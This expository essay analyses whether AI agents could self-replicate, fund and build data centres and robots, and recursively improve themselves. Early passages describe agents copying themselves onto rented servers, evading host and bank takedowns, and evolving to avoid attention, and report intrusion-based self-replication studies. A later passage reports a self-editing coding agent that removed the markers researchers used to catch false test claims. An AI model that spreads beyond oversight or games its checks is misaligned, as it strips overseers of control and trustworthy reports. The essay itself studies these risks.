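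Copies small enough for household hardware may not be capable of much. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls some of the devices in his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. A model like that would have trouble rewriting its own training code, though this was one evening's experiment and the model was far smaller than the one on the television boxes.

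### Copying the instructions and leaving the model behind

An agent that uses a company's model can copy itself without copying the model's weights. *Personality self-replicators* points out that OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a few text files, which hold their instructions, character and memory. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model runs on the company's computers.

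In the post's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself at a hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to start a small server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies its text files across and starts the second agent. Current models can easily do this. Copying becomes a problem when the owner stops watching, or when the copies make more copies that nobody asked for. Some hosting is free and some owners give their agents a credit card, so the first few copies might not have to earn money, but later ones would.

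Several companies could stop such agents if they noticed them. The host could close the server, the model company could block the account, and a bank could cancel the card. But a copy that breaks no obvious rules looks like any other small web program that calls a model. If one model company blocks it, the agent can switch to another, or to an open-weight model that somebody else hosts. The post compares the danger to computer viruses, which are expensive and annoying but don't threaten civilisation. In 2021, police from eight countries took down the network behind a malicious program called Emotet, but the program was spreading again within a year.

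The main concern in the post is evolution. Agents can edit their own text files, so copies will differ. Those whose files make them better at finding free hosting or avoiding attention will make more copies, and their versions of the files will become more common over time. No agent has to plan this. Getting better at spreading is a kind of self-improvement, but the underlying model still limits what the agents can do, and they would get smarter only when somebody else released a smarter model.

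One reader who ran an OpenClaw agent for research doubted that this would happen soon. The agent was useful only with an expensive model, and it kept asking for permission before acting. The reader expected both obstacles to weaken once open-weight models became as good as the leading models of early 2026. That seems right, although an agent that depended on a large open-weight model would still need somebody to run the model on many chips.

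### Whether copies could multiply faster than people remove them

Security specialists have mostly been less alarmed by these studies than the people who ran them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the technology consultant Jeff Watkins said that Palisade's agents had done a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also found the threat less novel than it seems. Watkins worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up attacks they already carry out. He also said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention.

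In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even medium monitoring might make the outcome look far less scary. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, had already answered such doubts by pointing to the trend. He thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months supports his view that improvement is fast, but all of it was on the same easy targets.

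Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their formal rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. But Scientific American quotes David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, calling separate research on an AI-driven worm a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures as soon as possible.

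A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If a third of attempts succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B, each copy has to make more than three attempts. Air and colleagues say that an attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, a copy could make 240 one-hour attempts and produce about 80 new copies, if it could find 240 badly protected servers with the right chips.

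It probably couldn't, because few of the machines on the internet have such chips. Ten days also seems too long for this kind of intrusion. An ordinary intruder can go unnoticed on a company's network, but a copy of a model uses expensive chips that the company bought or rented for a purpose, and somebody is likely to notice when their own work slows down. The owner of a television box might not notice for years, but the box can't run a strong model. An agent that needs good hardware for a long time may be better off renting it.

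## Can it get physical infrastructure built?

An agent that rents computers can only use what somebody else has already built. To get more, it would need new buildings, power lines and chips. It has no body to build them with, but it could pay contractors and leave the details to them, direct workers who don't know the trade step by step through earpieces, or operate robots. So far, only contractors can deliver anything as large as a data centre.

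### From farmland to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the construction of a very large data centre in Indiana using satellite images and regulatory filings. Amazon owns the chips there and Anthropic uses them.

| Date | Buildings running | Power for computing | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | none (land clearing begins) | 0 | – |
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 megawatts | $15.1 billion |
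| December 2025 | 11 | 626 megawatts | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 megawatts | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 megawatts | $39.3 billion |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 megawatts | $72.9 billion |

The first buildings took about 16 months and the first gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) about 32. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years across large sites from the start of construction to a gigawatt.

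In November 2026, New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second with about 946 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. About one in five of the ranking's power estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) still treats Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity.

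New Carlisle has cost about $38 million per megawatt. At that price, an agent that had turned its $300 into $1 billion could afford about 26 megawatts, or a fortieth of the site. It would then have to keep its data centre running. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including electricity, staff, and a share of the price of the chips and buildings. At that rate, 26 megawatts would cost over $220 million a year, and small sites probably cost more per megawatt.

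### What the agent would have to arrange

Land would be fairly easy to get. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that the New Carlisle site covers 1,200 acres for a planned 2.2 gigawatts. At the same ratio of land to power, the agent's site would need about 14 acres.

Permits are less predictable because neighbours can object. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition now threatens even projects that big technology companies support. An agent could write a good planning application and still be refused because residents oppose the project.

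Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist) reports that developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years. Engineers must first study how a new site would affect the grid, then work out which upgrades it needs and who pays for them. IFP, an American think tank, describes how speculative "phantom" projects slow this process. An unknown company with no customers might look like one. The federal government's current reforms apply to any site that draws more than 20 megawatts, so even the agent's small data centre would count as a large load.

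Many developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Majkut and colleagues cite a count of 28 gigawatts of gas-fired plants under development for data centres, though many may never be finished. An agent could also generate its own electricity, but it would then have to get a power station built as well.

Either way, it would need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University study which found that waiting times had grown from about six months to over two years since 2022. In a mid-2025 survey reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, waits averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers, 144 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid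 demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer manufacturer, described waits of up to 40 months.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there was no transformer shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar suppliers. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But if he is even partly right, an agent willing to write to every supplier in the world might get one sooner than a utility. Rich developers can also pay extra to be served first, but an agent with $1 billion could do this less often than Amazon.

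Chips are most of the cost of an AI data center. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Foxconn, which assembles the servers, that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest chips would cost up to $47 billion. Of that, $32 billion would pay for 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The building costs much less. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction without the chips at about $4 billion for 400 megawatts in the United States and $2.4 billion in China.

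Data centres employ few people relative to their cost. TechInformed reported that Anthropic's $50 billion building plan would create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. At the same ratio, a $1 billion site would need about 48 construction workers and 16 permanent staff, though a real one would probably need more because some roles must be filled whatever the site's size.

| Step | What an agent could do online | What needs a person |
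|---|---|---|
| Land | Find a plot, negotiate, pay | Surveying the ground, signing for the buyer |
| Permits | Prepare applications, answer written questions | Signing as the applicant, speaking at hearings |
| Grid connection | Apply, supply data, pay for studies | Signing the contract, inspecting and connecting the site |
| Electrical equipment | Compare suppliers, place orders | Approving drawings as a licensed engineer, installation |
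| Chips | Order and pay | Satisfying the seller about who the buyer is, installation |
| Construction | Choose a contractor, follow progress | Almost all of it |
| Staff | Advertise, interview, plan shifts | Replacing broken parts, guarding the site |

The details vary from place to place, but money is enough to deal with most of the items in the right-hand column. An ordinary company pays employees and professionals for signatures, surveys and inspections, and an agent that ran such a company could do the same. Money does less to shorten the waits, unless the agent buys a site that already has power.

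The agent also could not build in secret, because cleared land, roofs and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images to follow such projects, and normally assumes that a building will be running 150 days after its roof is finished. The online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that if a hostile AI built ordinary factories, people would see them and could attack before they were finished. However, a data centre that looked like any other might not alarm anyone, even if an agent had ordered it.

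### A chip factory

A data centre is mostly assembled from products that other firms sell. An agent that wanted to stop depending on those firms would eventually have to make its own chips, and according to the same post, chip factories are the main difficulty in a robotic build-out.

Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC was spending $65 billion on its first three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. New Carlisle has already cost more than one of those factories, so the factories are harder to build for reasons other than money. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, TSMC had finished constructing the second factory but didn't expect volume production until 2027. It had moved the date up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after its American customers urged it to hurry.

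The site employs over 3,500 people. TSMC plans to invest a total of $265 billion in the United States, according to a company statement published by NIST (2026). An agent starting from nothing would lack TSMC's experienced staff and suppliers, and no general contractor sells working chip factories to newcomers.

### Whether AI could manage without people

In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed about when AI could do without people altogether, as well as about automating chip factories. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI to include the mines, factories, power stations and robots that support the AI systems. Her test is whether the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

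Such a population would have to repair and replace whatever wore out just to avoid powering down, and it would also have to expand. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might begin by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually it would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and add buildings and power. Even if AI could run every power station, it would not be self-sufficient while people still ran them.

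Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it a less than 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast partly on Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, he had seen them bringing people lunch at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although as far as he knows no breakthrough was missing. He suspects that a mixture of repairs, reliability and thin profits slowed their spread. He expects humanoid robots to take even longer, with 10 to 20 years between a prototype that has all the physical abilities of a person and 100 million or a billion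 affordable machines.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee points to the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up an object with just enough force. Cotra thinks the AI that controls the robots is the bigger problem. If AI learned to use existing robot bodies, factories would already be making thousands of them a year.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives some support to Cotra's side with examples of how much a clever operator can do with a crude hand. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook. Lee more or less accepts this, since he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still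 do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of somebody who costs $30 an hour. That robot would save about $5,000 a week, so it would never pay for itself if it needed a $6,000 joint replacement every week.

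Lee also returns to unwritten expertise. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks, it might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that even without the training she expects firms to pay for, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. TSMC's first Arizona factory now performs about as well as its factories in Taiwan, so such knowledge can be transferred, at least when the people who have it are still available.

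Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI could build infrastructure without large robots, by designing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks the machines might take decades to develop.

### A person with an earpiece

The two came closest to agreeing about a weaker milestone, in which people still do the physical work but AI supplies all the knowledge. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

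Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the work the robots can't. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because that work is scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person can't also repair telephone lines in Ohio. Lee seems right for as long as the AI depends on a worldwide supply chain. A smaller industry that made fewer products in one place would need fewer people, but somebody would have to design it first.

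Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats this arrangement as the beginning of a much larger change. They expect three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots in automated factories replace the workers, and eventually very small machines do the building. For the opening stage they estimate how much more people could produce under AI direction:

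- advice in real time brings ordinary workers closer to the best ones: about 2 times the output
- better planning brings ordinary firms closer to the best ones: about 3 times
- people who have lost office jobs take up manual work: about 2 times

The product of these two figures is 12, rounded down to 10. That is probably too high. The best firms are better partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two figures counts some of the same advantage twice. Ten times the output would also take far more steel, electricity and machinery, which good instructions don't produce. And the AI managers tried so far have mostly created extra work for their staff. For example, Luna lost the shop's rota, and Mona left the baristas without bread.

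### Why robots might double every year

In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots build the factories that build more robots. This works if all the machines together can make every part that any of them needs, even if no single robot can copy itself. The speed then depends on the doubling time, which is how long the whole collection of machines takes to double.

They estimate it in two ways. One starts with American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment it held. At that rate, it could reproduce those buildings and equipment in about two years if it made nothing else. They accept that this ignores the cost of labour and the time needed to build factories, but they think automated factories would make up for that by running day and night. They then suppose that very capable AI management would speed everything up two to four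 times, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own price:

- $40,000 a year for a manual worker × 3 for working day and night × 2 for working as well as the best people = $240,000 a year
- $100,000 for a robot ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short a doubling time for the robot population. Robot makers now pay only for the use of existing factories, but a population that doubled so quickly would need new factories within weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would do the planning that people are now paid to do.

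Both estimates reach one year only by assuming a large speed-up from cheap, excellent AI, with little evidence for its size. Without that assumption, both rise to as much as two years. The note's main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years". Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling to speed up as makers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles a few times. If robots became half as expensive after every three doublings, and so doubled twice as fast, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. They suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six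 weeks. These examples show that living things can grow that fast, but they aren't evidence that anyone could design a machine that does the same and can also make an electrical transformer.

### Binder's estimate from industrial data

Binder uses the American government's input-output tables rather than guessing the price of a robot's work. The tables record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings each one held. An aluminium smelter, for instance, needs certain amounts of ore and electricity. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy must also make. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together without any of them running short.

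In a very simplified economy that makes only machines,

growth rate = new machines added in a year ÷ machines at the start

Suppose an economy has $150 worth of machines, which can make $100 worth of new machines each year after accounting for materials and repairs. If all the output goes into new machines, the economy grows by 67% in a year. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as Americans roughly do now, it grows by 13%. People have good reason to consume that much now, since extra factories are useless without workers to staff them, but robots would remove that limit.

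Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction time. If half the output went to people instead of growth, it would double every 20 months. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive ore would hardly slow growth. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

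Binder's estimate is the better of the two because it tracks materials through every industry instead of treating all factories as a single unit that reproduces itself. It also has growth starting more slowly, which is more believable because today's economy is good at making consumer goods but has few robots or spare machine tools. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

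But the yearly doubling begins only after AI can do all the work, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. He expects a few tasks to remain hard to automate but thinks this matters little. If people still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This works for tasks that anyone can learn quickly, but less well for Lee's examples, where the person has to be at a particular mine or know a particular machine.

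The tables may also hide small bottlenecks, because they measure industries by what they sell. Transformers are a tiny part of the economy, but a data centre can't run without one. Manufacturers have had eager customers and rising prices for several years. Since 2023 they have committed nearly $2 billion to new capacity in North America, but Power Magazine lists large plants that will open only in 2027 or 2028. Some of that delay comes from caution in an industry with a history of thin profits, and AI planners who were confident of demand might start sooner. Even so, the industry has been trying to grow quickly and has taken years to respond. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when the AI will arrive. That may be fair for the long run, but delays of that length make his model a poor guide to the first few years.

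His build-out also begins with investors putting large sums into robot factories. A lone agent would compete with them for machine tools and electricians.

### How many robots there are

Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings, so the time needed depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
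| 8 years | growth of factory robots in 2025 | about 106 years |
| 6 years | the latest doubling of the world's robots, according to Forethought | about 80 years |
| 2 years | American manufacturing, with no allowance for better management | about 27 years |
| 1 year | the estimates by Forethought and Binder | about 13 years |

If robots also became cheaper with experience, at the rate in the earlier example, the 13 years would shrink to less than six.

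The slower rates are for robots in general, most of which are arms bolted to a factory floor. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years.

Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to 16,000, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?*. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count of 19,100 for the same half-year, up from about 5,100 a year earlier, and includes a forecast of 60,000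 for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030.

That forecast implies yearly shipments will double about every 16 months. If that pace continued after 2030, makers would ship 100 million humanoids a year by about 2040. Very few products have grown that fast for so long, and such growth is easier early on, when the numbers are small.

Most of these robots don't yet do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That is about 4,000 robots in six months for factories and warehouses, whereas factories installed over 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025. TechNode puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%, but it probably counts hired performers and shop assistants as commercial.

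The robots used in industry mostly carry, sort and inspect things. AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of them on production lines for electronics and car parts, and its rival Galbot has tested one on the lines of the battery maker CATL. Binder adds that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These tasks are useful but much simpler than repairing a power station.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments more than tripled in a year, which may already be part of that sign. He also wanted to see how much the robots cost to run and how often they break, which shipment counts don't measure.

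## Would more hardware make it a better AI?

An agent that acquired a data center could run more copies of itself or spend longer on each problem, but its weights would stay the same. To become a better AI, it would have to change something about itself.

### Five ways to improve

"Improve itself" can mean at least five things, and their costs differ hugely. The third row of the table uses the earlier example of an eight-chip server at $3 per chip per hour.

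| What changes | Rough cost | Physical infrastructure | Could an agent do it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes and tools | the price of running the model | none of its own | yes |
| The model it calls | a higher bill or a bigger server | none of its own | yes, if somebody has released a better one |
| The weights of an open-weight model, through further training | about $4,000 for a week, plus data | rented chips | yes, for narrow skills |
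| The whole model, trained from nothing | millions of dollars for a modest one, billions for a leading one | a large data centre, owned or rented | probably not a leading one |
| The chips | billions of dollars and several years | a chip factory, owned or hired | no, though AI already helps chip engineers |

The first three need no new buildings. Even the last two don't require the agent to own buildings, since Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. An agent would have to build for itself only if it couldn't rent enough hardware or wanted hardware that nobody else could switch off.

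Switching models gives the agent the most improvement for the money, because someone else has already paid for the training. But the agent can then improve only as fast as other people release better models, and its rivals can switch to them on the same day.

Further training is the cheapest option that changes the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a small open-weight model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. After practice at writing useful notes, it answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it forgot earlier ones. An agent could use a similar method to learn a supplier's habits, but that is far short of becoming a better researcher.

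### Agents that rewrite their own software

The best-known demonstration of an agent improving itself changed only the scaffold. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads a record of a task it failed, then edits its own code to do better. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

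After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in published software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary, as agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, make more precise edits, and choose among several attempted solutions. Most of these changes also helped when the researchers put a different model inside the scaffold.

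The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and scoring their offspring. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly for calls to the model, so the system needed money but no hardware of its own. One version also cheated when the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. It removed the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

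In 2026 Zhang and others followed this with *Hyperagents*, in which an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to come up with changes. They tested it on coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics. Some of its inventions, such as a lasting memory of what had worked, carried over from one field to another. This is closer to recursive self-improvement because the agent gets better at improving, but the agent's underlying model stayed fixed.

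A fixed model seems to be a serious limit. About six months after the first of these papers, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% on the full set of SWE-bench problems that Zhang and Hu's team had drawn from. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differed, but an agent that waited for the new model would probably have gained more than one that spent those months editing its own code.

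### How much AI research AI already does

Larger gains therefore depend on the research that produces new models. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, around September 2027.

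The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are quite possible, because in the January version METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

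Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The agents whose two research papers were rejected showed similarly poor judgement.

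The companies' internal figures are lower than estimates based on METR's results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, making the internal figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may come from real tasks that were impossible as set, which would keep an agent below 80% however good it was. But there is also a gap at the 50% level. The agents that OpenAI's researchers use complete slightly less than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, while METR's best result at that level is 27 hours.

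OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person in the research organisation worked. The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents. Staff were asking colleagues for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. Yet a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

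This activity might not make AI improve any faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

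A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he meant that AI was helping researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and he said people would continue to oversee the process. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. His claim may be compatible with the October finding, since AI can help with many parts of the work, or get products out sooner, without changing how fast capability rises. The October finding is better evidence of that rate because it rests on measurements, though it may already be out of date.

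METR found that Anthropic's models were clearly improving faster than before. Its staff spent 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

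But the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report is still hard to dismiss, partly because its conclusion surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

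### Three feedback loops

Recursive self-improvement could make progress accelerate, a process the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and called an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides this process into three loops. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts a better training method as if it were extra hardware. For example, a method that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute.

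| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay before a gain feeds back | Chance that this loop alone keeps speeding up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI developers | about three months to train a model, less for later adjustments | about 50% | about a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | research at firms like Nvidia and TSMC | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | about 65% | about a million-fold |
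| Chip production | mining, building factories and running them | years | about 80% | about 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, and production also needs robots.

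The loops add to one another. The estimated chance of accelerating progress is about 75% with the first two running and about 90% with all three. These figures are rough judgements and leave out anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation or war. Estimates of how far AI could improve are even more speculative. Each recent generation of models has used about a thousand times more effective compute than the one before, so a trillion-fold gain from software would be worth about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

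The slowest loop is the most likely to keep speeding up, because robots that build robots can keep doubling their number. A small gain in software would soon stop leading to more gains if each one were harder to find than the last. In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, software and chip research aren't enough on their own, and progress accelerates sharply only after years of building factories.

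A lone agent would be at a disadvantage in all three loops. Software research needs no new factories, but whoever already has the most chips and the best methods can do it fastest. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a software explosion could concentrate power in a single company. An agent on a rented server would be competing with that company and probably also paying to use its models.

### Whether software can improve without more chips

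The first loop matters most to the original argument, because an AI that could improve its software indefinitely on the same chips wouldn't need to build anything. Whether it could depends largely on one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. In the simplest version of the model,

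time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what that range would mean if the first doubling took three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousand-fold gain |
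|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | under 8 months |

The evidence is therefore compatible with both an explosion and almost nothing happening. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of computing range from 0.8 to 3.5, and most are above 1. The growth in the bottom row is probably too fast in any case, because the later doublings would take days and training a new model takes months.

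The formula also assumes that having more researchers is equivalent to getting more research. Critics point out that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks, and speeding up that work further could not get it below five. The usual answer is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones.

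In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour could replace compute. The same data led to opposite conclusions in two versions of their model. In one, labour and compute were good substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which accounted for experiments on leading models getting bigger as the models do, they were complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

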